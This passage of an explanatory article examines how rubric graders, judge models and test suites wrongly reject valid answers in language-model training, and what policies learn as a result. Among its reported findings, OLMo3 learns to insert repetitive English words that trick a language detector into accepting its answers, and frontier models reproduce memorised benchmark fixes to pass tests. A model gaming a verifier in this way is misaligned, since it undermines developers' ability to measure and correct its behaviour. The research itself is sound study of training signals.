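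The later edition also reports that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, drawn from a benchmark of professional work and one of command-line tasks, less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Such a rubric can give a low score to an answer that gets the essentials right but skips secondary details. The "expert panel" that decided what was essential was five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the finding is one model's opinion of the experts' weights.

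The number of valid answers that lose marks depends on both how many rubrics are rigid and how often the policy gives answers that their criteria exclude. The criterion requiring Heron's formula does little harm if 99 per cent of correct solutions use the formula, but a lot if half of them use the triangle's height. In the chest-pain conversation from *JHealthBench-L*, one faulty criterion failed every response.

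### Judges compared with people

Other studies take the criteria as given and measure how accurately a judge applies them. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 3,486 verdicts on whether responses follow instructions about content, format, order or style. The criteria came from existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. Nine open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the responses.

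The researchers kept only cases that are hard to judge. Four models first marked all the criteria for a response in one pass, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. Cases on which they now agreed became the Easy set, with 2,034 verdicts. For the others, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Cases on which these two agreed became the Hard set, with 1,452 verdicts, and the researchers dropped the rest.

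GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.4 per cent on the Easy set and 56.0 per cent on the Hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of truly met criteria that the judge passes and the share of truly unmet criteria that it fails, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The paper does not report separately how often GPT-4o failed met criteria and how often it passed unmet ones. Balanced accuracy gives only the sum of these two error rates, which is about 31 percentage points on the Easy set. GPT-4o might have failed 5 per cent of met criteria and passed 26 per cent of unmet ones, or the other way round.

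The labels are imperfect too. Two people checked a random 160 of them and agreed with 85.0 per cent, so a judge that matched those people exactly would have scored only about 85 per cent on that sample. The way the researchers built the Hard set also affects some models' scores. o3 had the best score, 84.8 per cent, but it helped to decide the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 per cent, but it was one of the four models whose disagreements the researchers used to select the cases.

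Pan and colleagues also show how much a score can depend on the choice of judge. They had three judges mark the same responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When each judge marked the whole checklist at once, without explaining its verdicts, GPT-5.1 gave the responses 55 per cent and GPT-4o 80 per cent. When the judges took one criterion at a time and reasoned first, the scores ranged from 62 to 74 per cent. GPT-5.1 may have rejected good work or GPT-4o may have accepted bad work, but the difference in scores is not enough to tell which.

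*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose rubrics form the long expert-written collection in *RIFT*, directly compares language models' verdicts with people's. The benchmark has 101 prompts for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports, and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Three commercial systems produced 303 reports, which nine annotators and three language models judged. When the only verdicts were "met" and "not met", agreement between models and people, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76. It fell to 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added as a third verdict.

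The F1 for a verdict is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). For the verdict "met", TP is the number of criteria that both judge and annotator pass, FP the number that only the judge passes, and FN the number that only the annotator passes. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for each verdict. Like balanced accuracy, it doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are wrong fails or wrong passes. Suppose annotators find 50 of 100 criteria met. One judge's only mistakes are failing 25 of those 50, and another's are passing 25 of the 50 unmet criteria. Both have a macro F1 of 0.73, within the range that Sharma and colleagues found, but the first has a false-negative rate of 50 per cent on criteria and the second has a rate of zero.

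The more reliable two-way scheme is also harsher, because it counts partly satisfied criteria as failures. Switching to it lowered the three systems' average scores by 6 to 8 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from reports that covered a topic adequately in an unexpected way, and some from reports that were incomplete.

For HealthBench, which covers medicine, Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 between the model grader and human judgment. This is slightly lower than the figure for research reports, but the two are not directly comparable because the responses, criteria and annotators all differ. The share of criteria that the responses meet also differs, and that alone affects macro F1.

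The annotators in *ResearchRubrics* decided whether a report met each criterion as written, so these figures leave out any marks that valid reports lost to rigid criteria.

### Test suites that reject working code

Audits of coding benchmarks address the question more directly, because an engineer can read a failed test and see whether correct code could pass it. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives a project's code and the description of a real software issue, then writes a fix that must pass a set of hidden tests. The tests come from the project developers' fix, so they can favour that solution, just as a rubric written from a reference answer can favour that answer.

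In 2024, OpenAI noted that the tests in SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. It introduced a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified, for which software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

Many faults remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems, or about 82.

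| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details the description does not require | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

Narrow tests most closely resemble rigid criteria. One problem requires a Python tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers wrote a helper function called get_annotation for this, and the tests import it by name, but the problem description never mentions it. A working fix that gives the function another name fails before the tests can check what it does.

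Wide tests penalise an answer for leaving out something the problem didn't ask for. The developers of a mathematics library fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark problem based on that fix describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

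The 59.4 per cent applies to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark, and the 49 with narrow tests make up 9.8 per cent. Both figures are minimums, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. A problem that o3 solves consistently can still have a test that rejects a different correct fix.

Neither figure measures the share of correct fixes that the tests reject. Some models guess the expected function name, so a narrow test does not reject every correct fix. If 10 per cent of problems had narrow tests, each of those tests rejected 80 per cent of correct fixes, and models wrote correct fixes equally often for all problems, the false-negative rate would be 8 per cent.

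Memorisation can lower the apparent rate at which valid answers are marked down. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of some problem descriptions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. A model that has memorised the developers' fix tends to use the expected names and pass a narrow test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. The tests for one of these tasks required an option called edit_only that the description did not specify, so an equally good programmer who did not already know of the option would have failed. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from the software's release history.

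OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Not all of these reject valid work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. According to the aggregator NeuronFeed, human reviewers also flagged 9.4 per cent of tasks for tests that check too little and can let wrong code through.

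The newer benchmark's 30 per cent is more fairly compared with the older benchmark's 16.4 per cent, which is a minimum, than with its 59.4 per cent. The 30 per cent covers the whole of the newer benchmark, while the 59.4 per cent covers only a difficult quarter of the older one. The two audits may also have counted different faults.

### Answer matchers in mathematics

False negatives should be easiest to count in mathematics, where an expert can usually settle whether a final answer is right. The usual grader is a rule-based answer matcher, a program that extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its formatting and compares it with the reference answer. It does not check the method, and its mistakes mostly involve how the answer is written.

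For instance, a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 4 has an area of 3√15/4, or about 2.905. If the prompt does not ask for an exact form, all four answers below are valid.

| Final answer | Comparison of the text | Comparison by an algebra program |
|---|---|---|
| 3√15/4 | accepts | accepts |
| √135/4 | rejects | accepts |
| 0.75√15 | rejects | accepts |
| 2.905 | rejects | accepts only if it allows for rounding |

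A matcher that looks only inside a marked box can also miss a correct answer given in an ordinary sentence. *TinyV* (2025) counted rejections of correct answers in mathematics training data. Any such count depends heavily on the problems and the policy. Sets, intervals and formulas can be written in many more ways than whole numbers, and a policy that has learned the format the matcher accepts will lose few marks even if the matcher is crude. A low rate of wrongly rejected answers in mathematics is also weak evidence about rubrics, because a matcher never has to decide whether an unusual method or piece of advice is acceptable.

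### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The published percentages have different units and selection rules.

| Source | What it counts | Which cases | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aich and colleagues, April edition | rubrics | a small sample from five collections | a misaligned or rigid requirement |
| Pan and colleagues | verdicts on criteria | cases on which four judges first disagreed | a wrong verdict in either direction |
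| Sharma and colleagues | verdicts on criteria | 303 research reports | a disagreement with annotators in either direction |
| OpenAI, on SWE-bench Verified | problems | 138 that o3 often failed | faulty tests or a faulty description |
| OpenAI, on SWE-bench Pro | problems | tasks across the benchmark | any defect that breaks the task |

These studies do not give the information needed to convert one unit into another. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of met criteria, independently, and a valid response meets all ten equally weighted criteria in its rubric. Under a weighted sum, the response loses 5 per cent of its marks on average. If the rule requires all ten criteria to hold, the same judge will reject the response about 40 per cent of the time.

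Audits that focus on hard cases overestimate the general rate, often by a lot. Suppose the reviewers in the invented audit had checked only 200 rejections on which two judges disagreed, and had found 60 valid answers. Applying that 30 per cent rate to all 2,000 rejections would give 600 valid answers instead of 180. The coding audit has a similar bias because it sampled problems that a strong model keeps failing. Tests that reject correct fixes cause some of those failures, so the sample will contain an unusually large share of bad tests.

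*RubricEval* kept 3,486 of the 20,685 criteria in its source benchmarks, or 17 per cent. GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict on 28.8 per cent of the criteria that were kept. If it were wrong on only 3 per cent of the rest, its overall error rate would be about 7 per cent. The 3 per cent is an assumption, but any plausible value would give an overall rate well below 28.8 per cent.

Selecting cases where judges disagree can also hide errors. Judges tend to agree when a criterion is clear but wrong, like the one that required Brazilian emergency numbers. The first step of *RubricEval* discards unanimous verdicts. This filter is suitable for testing judges, but using it to audit a whole grader would overstate the judge's errors and miss many of the rubric's errors.

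### The rate inside a training run

None of these studies reports how often a rubric grader marks down valid whole responses during a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues come closer because they tested the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*, but they measured only its verdicts on single criteria. Hasanbeig and colleagues report error rates for *RubricCraft* on benchmark tasks, not during training.

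Benchmark figures may not carry over to training, because the policy changes as it learns. An early policy may produce few valid answers. A later one may produce many, or it may have stopped using the methods that the rubric penalises, which would lower the measured false-negative rate without any improvement in the rubric. A single audit at the end of training would miss the valid answers that the grader had already discouraged, so reviewers would need samples from several stages.

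They would also need a definition of "marked down" that suits group-relative training, where a rollout has no fixed pass mark. One measure is how often the grader scores a valid rollout below an invalid one for the same prompt. This is better than counting valid rollouts with a negative advantage, because even a perfect grader gives some rollouts a negative advantage when all of them are valid but some are better than others. In the first triangle example, answers A and B are valid and C and D are invalid, which makes four pairs of one valid and one invalid answer. The grader ranks three of the pairs correctly and puts B below C, an error rate of one in four.

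## What does a model learn when correct answers are marked wrong?

The triangle grader's one wrong ranking, B below C, changes the training signal for all four answers. The rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and differ from it by +0.5, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.5. Their standard deviation is √(0.52/4), or 0.36. Dividing the differences by 0.36 gives the advantages in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows what the advantages would have been if the grader had given B full marks.

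| Answer | Advantage with B at 0.4 | Advantage with B at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct, by Heron | +1.39 | +0.86 |
| B: correct, by the height | −0.28 | +0.86 |
| C: Heron with a slip | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| D: wrong throughout | −1.39 | −1.59 |

When B scores 0.4, the update makes B less likely and C more likely. The advantage applies to every token in a response, so the policy becomes less likely to produce B's correct height and total and more likely to produce C's multiplication error. A's advantage is also about 60 per cent larger than it should be, because B no longer shares the top score. Both effects make the policy more likely to use Heron's formula.

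Dr. GRPO uses the differences without dividing them. Their signs are the same, so B still loses ground to C.

A rigid criterion distorts the update only when the rollouts in a group differ on it. *RuACT* (2026), a study of criteria that have no effect on training, shows why. If every rollout gets the same verdict on a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. Suppose all four rollouts use the triangle's height and two of them reach 84. The rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A perfect grader that paid 1, 1, 0 and 0 would produce exactly the same advantages. (Without the division they would be ±0.2 instead of ±0.5, which is the right direction but a weaker push.)

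The criterion that required responses to tell Japanese users to call a Brazilian emergency number is a similar case. If the 54 responses that failed it had been rollouts of one policy, the criterion would not have changed a GRPO update based on a weighted sum. But if one rollout had given a Brazilian number, it would have gained 9 points over the rest, and training would have reinforced the wrong number.

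Wrongly rejecting valid answers can slow learning, leave the policy with nothing to learn from on some prompts, or train it to stop using valid methods. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the grader's mistakes are random or related to some feature of the answers.

### Random mistakes slow learning

Consider a grader that gives every answer either 1 or 0. Let a be its false-negative rate and b its false-positive rate, the share of invalid answers that it accepts. Its errors are random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is valid. A valid answer then earns 1 − a on average and an invalid one earns b, so the gap between them is

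(1 − a) − b = 1 − a − b

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects, and it randomly rejects a share a of valid answers and accepts a share b of invalid ones. If a share v of rollouts is valid, the average reward is v(1 − a) + (1 − v)b. Subtracting this average leaves valid answers with an expected signal of (1 − v)(1 − a − b) and invalid ones with −v(1 − a − b). A perfect grader would give 1 − v and −v, so random errors multiply the expected signal by 1 − a − b, without changing its direction as long as a + b is less than 1. If the grader rejects 20 per cent of valid answers and accepts 10 per cent of invalid ones, 70 per cent of the signal remains.

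The same factor applies to a single yes-or-no criterion in a rubric, where it equals the reward gain that Fan and colleagues describe. A judge's random misreadings therefore act like a lower weight on that criterion.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, that the factor is exact only for methods that subtract the mean reward and do no further scaling. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the added effect of dividing by the standard deviation. By their formula, the error rates above leave about 70 per cent of the signal when half the answers are valid, but only about 47 per cent when nine in ten are. When nearly all answers are valid, a perfect grader's rewards barely vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the few real failures. False negatives increase the standard deviation,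 which removes much of that magnification.

Rad and colleagues predict that training with random grading errors reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect grader if the factor is above zero, but takes longer, with roughly twice as many steps at a factor of 0.5. At zero the policy would learn nothing, and below zero it would get steadily worse. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

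The theory also implies that false negatives slow training most in its later stages. If a grader never rejects a valid answer, the policy's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. If the grader sometimes rejects valid answers, the error rate falls only in proportion to 1/t. Reaching an error rate of 0.1 per cent then takes ten times as many steps as reaching 1 per cent, instead of about three times as many.

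Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning often lowers the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiment, the score was 16.0 with a factor of 0.3 made up mostly of false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, sampling 16 rollouts per problem. With probability p, they inverted every test result for the whole group, making a fresh random decision each time a problem came up. Inverting everything reverses the sign of every advantage. The expected advantage is therefore (1 − 2p) times the true one, which is the formula above with a and b both equal to p. (A separate penalty for answers without a code block stayed in place.)

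They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems, using the correct test results, and averaged the scores over two evaluations late in training.

| Chance of inverting a group | Share of signal left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Losing 40 per cent of the signal lowered performance by less than one point, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

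Rubric graders may have less room for error than this, because a judge usually misreads one response in a group, not all 16. Plesner and colleagues also tested individual errors, at a rate of 10 per cent. Inverting all the results of individual rollouts lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, and inverting individual test results lowered it to 0.852, while inverting whole groups left it at 0.883. Group-level errors leave each group's ranking either intact or fully reversed, whereas errors in individual answers scramble the order within a group. Each kind of individual error was tested in two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

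In the part of the study closest to rubric grading, the reward came from a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. Training reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real test results. Both judges recognised more than 90 per cent of the passes, so a low false-negative rate was not enough to make a good training signal. There was only one run per judge.

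Other studies of random errors seem to disagree. According to Gupta and Joshi, one group reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.02 on a standard test, against 75.85 with clean rewards. Another group found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the difference to the training set-up. The second group used a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model, and left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. The evidence also comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a version of Qwen.

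Slower learning is therefore well documented for answer matchers and test suites, but not for rubrics. The closest rubric experiment in the review used deliberately damaged rubrics. Removing criteria lowered the results gradually, while reversing them cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Gupta and Joshi interpret this as the difference between a small positive factor and a negative one. Neither kind of damage is the same as a judge randomly failing valid answers, but the formula gives good reason to expect that such a judge would also slow learning.

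### Mistakes that follow a feature of the answer

Suppose a policy answers triangle problems correctly using Heron's formula 40 per cent of the time, correctly using the base and height 10 per cent of the time, and incorrectly the other 50 per cent. One grader rejects a random 20 per cent of valid answers, while another accepts every Heron solution and rejects every height solution. Both have a false-negative rate of 20 per cent and give an average reward of 0.4, but they train the policy differently. The table shows the expected reward for each type of answer minus the average.

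| Answer | Perfect grader | Random rejections | Rejects the height method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by Heron | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Correct, by the height | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With random rejections, four accepted height solutions outweigh each rejected one. The second grader gives every height solution the same negative signal as a wrong answer, and sampling more rollouts only makes that signal more reliable. The policy's accuracy still rises, because Heron solutions are reinforced even more strongly than they would be with a perfect grader, so a developer who watches only accuracy would see little wrong.

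*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *systematic* when it depends on the question and the answer. The rate of systematic errors can change during training, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever the grader rejects. Real verifiers make such errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between answer-checking errors on rollouts for the same prompt, where independent errors would give zero. The errors depended on the form of the model's answer.

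Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors in the reward by training two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so they could add errors to the training reward and still measure true accuracy. Training ran for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four rollouts per problem. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and got similar results with two other variants.

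Some of the verifiers rejected correct answers at random, and others rejected them based on their format. One rejected any correct answer that contained the marker that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another rejected correct answers without that marker. The marker was the most common formatting pattern when the same training ran with a perfect verifier. The table gives the share of answers that were correct on 500 new problems after training.

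| Correct answers that the verifier rejected | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20% at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50% at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Those with the LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Those without the LaTeX marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Before training, the two models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent right at the same sampling setting, so both improved a great deal with every version of the verifier. Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false negatives, like random ones, mainly delay learning. The model first stops using the format that the verifier rejects and then learns normally. Systematic false positives were far more harmful, and in some cases destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

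"Delay" describes Qwen3 better than OLMo3, which finished 8.9 points short when the verifier required the LaTeX marker and 13.5 points short when it rejected half of all correct answers. More training might have closed those gaps, but the runs do not show that it would.

The most extreme verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first almost no responses earned a reward. Then Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misclassify its responses. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with the format rules.

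These policies could recover because they could always give a correct answer that the verifier would accept, and switching to it did not make their arithmetic less accurate. Many rigid rubric criteria can also be satisfied correctly. A policy can state the semi-perimeter and use Heron's formula, or adopt straight-line depreciation, and still be right. But when a criterion is built on a false premise, satisfying it can require a wrong answer. The only way to satisfy the criterion about Brazilian emergency numbers is to give a Japanese user the wrong number, so a policy that learns to avoid the penalty learns to give worse advice.

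Naturally occurring false negatives also seem to slow early learning and lower a model's final score. Gupta and Joshi cite *TinyV*, in which the mistakes of an ordinary mathematics matcher had both effects. They also describe a study of random and format-dependent errors in which Llama-3.2-3B got worse at tasks other than the one it was training on. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

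### Prompts that teach nothing

A policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, so it learns nothing from a prompt when the grader rejects every answer, valid or not. The English-rejecting verifier rejected nearly every rollout at the start, and learning began only once it accepted some. Egashira and colleagues point out that a verifier that rejects everything in one subject would keep the policy from improving in that subject, though they did not test this. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a prompt the policy never answers correctly stays unsolved for the same reason, even with a perfect grader.

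The average signal can hide how many groups give the model nothing to learn from. Plesner and colleagues analysed a case in which false negatives and false positives each affect whole groups, independently of each other. A false-negative event alone turns every reward in the group to 0, and a false-positive event alone turns every reward to 1, so in both cases the group's advantages vanish. With a false-negative rate of 20 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the advantages are unchanged 72 per cent of the time, vanish 26 per cent of the time and reverse 2 per cent of the time. On average 70 per cent of the signal remains, as before, but most of the loss comes from groups whose advantages vanish.

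Such losses may do little harm if they fall on different prompts each time. In a single exploratory run with a false-negative rate of 50 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best score was 0.896, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5 per cent. Each problem was repeated, with grading errors assigned at random each time. Repetition would not help if a prompt's valid answers always failed the same faulty criterion, and Plesner and colleagues say they did not model such persistent errors.

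Parts of a rubric can have no effect on what a model learns. *RuACT* tracked 122,768 pairs of a medical prompt and a rubric criterion while Qwen3-4B trained on them. No rollout satisfied the criterion in 25.2 per cent of the pairs, and every rollout did in another 35.7 per cent, so about 61 per cent of the pairs had no influence on which rollouts the update favoured.

It is unclear what share of these cases comes from valid answers being marked wrong. A criterion that no rollout satisfies may be rigid or mistaken, or it may be a sound requirement that the policy is too weak to meet. The cause is also hard to identify with answer checkers. Xin found about 6.5 times as many groups with identical rewards as would be expected if errors were independent and prompts were equally hard, but noted that differences in prompt difficulty could also explain the excess.

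A rubric's partial credit offers some protection. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains models to search for information, added rubric scores to a reward based on the final answer. This created some variation to learn from in 32 to 42 per cent of the groups where every rollout had earned the same reward. The effect was strongest when every answer was wrong, with the share of groups without variation falling by 54 to 61 per cent. But if all three of the triangle's criteria had to hold, the policy would learn nothing from a group containing only height solutions and wrong answers.

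### Methods that drop out of use

The clearest case of a policy abandoning a valid way of answering is Qwen3's switch to Chinese. An English-speaking user would see a serious loss, but it did not show up in the accuracy figures because the researchers' perfect checker graded only the final number. A policy that stopped using a triangle's height to find its area would be just as hard to spot, since it could score 100 per cent on triangles with Heron's formula alone.

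It is also hard to tell how much of such a loss the grader causes. In Rad and colleagues' theory, GRPO narrows the policy's range of correct methods even when the grader is perfect, because the method the policy samples most often receives the most reinforcement. They derive a threshold equal to the sum of the squared shares of the correct methods. A method's share grows if it is above the threshold and shrinks if it is below. In the example above, Heron's formula accounts for 80 per cent of correct answers and the height method for 20 per cent, so the threshold is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The share of Heron's formula grows and that of the height method shrinks, although both receive full marks. A rigid criterion would speed up this decline, so measuring its effect would require a second training run with the same prompts and a grader that accepts both methods.

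Researchers often look for this kind of narrowing by giving a model many attempts at each problem. OLMo3 solved 96.2 per cent of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts after training with the perfect verifier, and 90.0 per cent after training with the faulty one that required the LaTeX marker. But this measure can miss narrowing, because a model with one reliable method scores well even if it has stopped using others.

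Rubric rewards are predicted, but not yet shown, to make models lose valid methods. Egashira and colleagues list rubric-based rewards among the settings where their findings still need testing. The advantage calculation works the same way for a rubric score as for a verifier's 1 or 0, so a criterion that requires Heron's formula should make the policy less likely to use the height method whenever both methods appear in a group.

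Partial credit probably changes when training suppresses the height method. Early in training, a group might contain one height solution and three wrong answers like D. The rewards are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, and the height solution has an advantage of +1.73. Later, once the policy reliably applies Heron's formula, the same solution might be grouped with three perfect Heron solutions. The rewards are then 0.4, 1, 1 and 1, and its advantage is −1.73. Training thus reinforces the height method first and suppresses it later, so a developer who checked only the early steps would see the method becoming more common.

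## How can a rubric be written to admit answers nobody listed?

A rubric that penalises a valid method can train the policy to abandon it, so a lot depends on how the criteria are worded before training starts. Vague criteria leave too much to the judge, and lists of acceptable answers omit whatever their writer did not think of. Human examiners have dealt with this problem for much longer than machine-learning researchers have, and German courts have set rules for it.

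### How human examiners leave room

In Germany, candidates must pass law exams to enter the legal profession, and they can challenge their grades in court. According to *SoK*, the review of legal grading, the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Under this rule, examiners can still give a thinly argued alternative fewer points than a well-argued one. German courts also forbid examiners to penalise an error twice, for example by deducting marks for later reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier decision.

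Examiners often disagree widely about the same script when they have no point scheme. In one German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script with a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In another, by Strecker and colleagues, the spread was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. However, under a scheme, an alternative answer gets credit only if the scheme's author listed it or the grader departs from the scheme. German examiners may do so, because the Federal Fiscal Court ruled in 2014 that a point scheme is an aid and does not bind them. Most model judges are not allowed to depart from the rubric, so the rubric has to provide for alternative answers.

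*SoK* proposes a rubric that gives points for stating a legal requirement, applying the facts to it and weighing the arguments, but none for a conclusion without reasoning. If a dispute affects only the conclusion, a single criterion can credit the argument whichever way the candidate decides.

Some decisions also change which later steps arise, and the rubric then needs a separate path. Suppose question A is worth 4 points and determines whether question B, worth 6 points, arises. A candidate who defensibly answers no to A has no reason to discuss B and should not lose points for omitting it. If the candidate answers no by mistake, the examiner judges what follows against that answer and chooses how many points to deduct for the mistake. Any new error within B still counts separately.

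Marking B "not applicable" leaves open whether its points still count toward the total. If they do, a perfect answer on the short path earns 4 out of 10, or 0.4, which penalises a legitimate solution. If they don't, the total drops to 4 and the same answer earns 1.0, while a candidate who answers A perfectly and half of B earns 0.7 for more work. *SoK* recommends weighting the paths for equal performance instead of equal length, and leaves the exact rule to the examiner. The normalised weighted sum used in training divides by the total weight of all criteria, so by default it penalises the short path.

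For each criterion, the proposed rubric also distinguishes between "not met", "not applicable", "uncertain", and "check failed". If an answer contradicts itself, the judge must not choose the path that scores best.

None of this helps with a solution path that nobody foresaw. *SoK* would send such an answer to the examiner even if the judge is confident. It also allows for a small overall component, perhaps a tenth of the points, which a grader can award for an unforeseen but sound solution if they write down the reason. That is too little to make up for the points an answer loses when the rubric excludes its method. In the triangle example, the component would raise the correct answer B from 0.4 to 0.46 and lower the wrong answer C from 0.6 to 0.54, so C would still score higher.

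Referral suits exams, where a human has to read every script anyway. In training, 20,000 prompts with 16 rollouts each produce 320,000 responses in one pass, so people can read only a small sample.

Testing programmes for high-stakes exams also check the grading itself. Graders calibrate on common scripts, and programmes hide scripts with known scores among the rest to catch graders who become stricter or more lenient. The US NextGen bar exam has adopted a system in which two graders score written answers independently, with adjudication. *SoK* proposes a similar trial for model judges, in which the developer runs answers with known outcomes through the rubric and the judge before real grading starts. An empty answer must score near zero, padding must not raise a score, an answer that loses its decisive reason must lose the credit for it, and a defensible alternative must keep its credit.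 Testing the triangle rubric on answer B would have exposed the fault before training.

The review found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested with alternative solutions or follow-on errors. Two studies suggest that such tests would find problems. On BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, the model judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution's. In a Thai bar-exam study, three examiners disagreed on points the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 scored in line with the majority reading or close to it, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible.

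### Narrowing the question

Another approach keeps the criteria strict and changes the question so that it has fewer good answers. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that no list of criteria could cover all the valid responses to a request as broad as "explain machine learning".

Making a question more specific can produce a rubric that no sampled response satisfies. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model, given no further guidance, rewrote this as a question about the upper limit of the normal range for men aged 20 to 50 in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. Its rubric required the figure 916 ng/dL and an explicit attribution to the guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so the policy would have learned nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in other cases where the rewritten question depended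 on a document that the models could not consult.

Their own procedure works as follows.

1. Four strong models answer the original question, and the system breaks their answers into *key points*, small pieces of knowledge that a full answer should contain.
2. A model chooses one or two key points and writes a realistic scenario that a solver can resolve only by reasoning to them. These points must form the only valid core answer to the new question.
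3. A model checks the result and discards it if the key points no longer answer the question, the scenario gives the answer away or its conditions conflict.
4. A model compares a strong response with one from the policy and turns the differences into criteria.
5. A filter keeps only questions on which the policy's pass rate is between 20 and 50 per cent.

For the testosterone question, this produced a scenario about a sports-medicine consultant whose patient, an Olympic powerlifter, has a morning level of 1,450 ng/dL. One criterion required the response to consider ruling out natural causes, and another to consider outside sources of the hormone. Ten of the 13 criteria distinguished among the four sampled responses.

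The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 such questions and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a judge model compares pairs of responses.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Questions reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
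| Full method | 76.5 | 58.9 |

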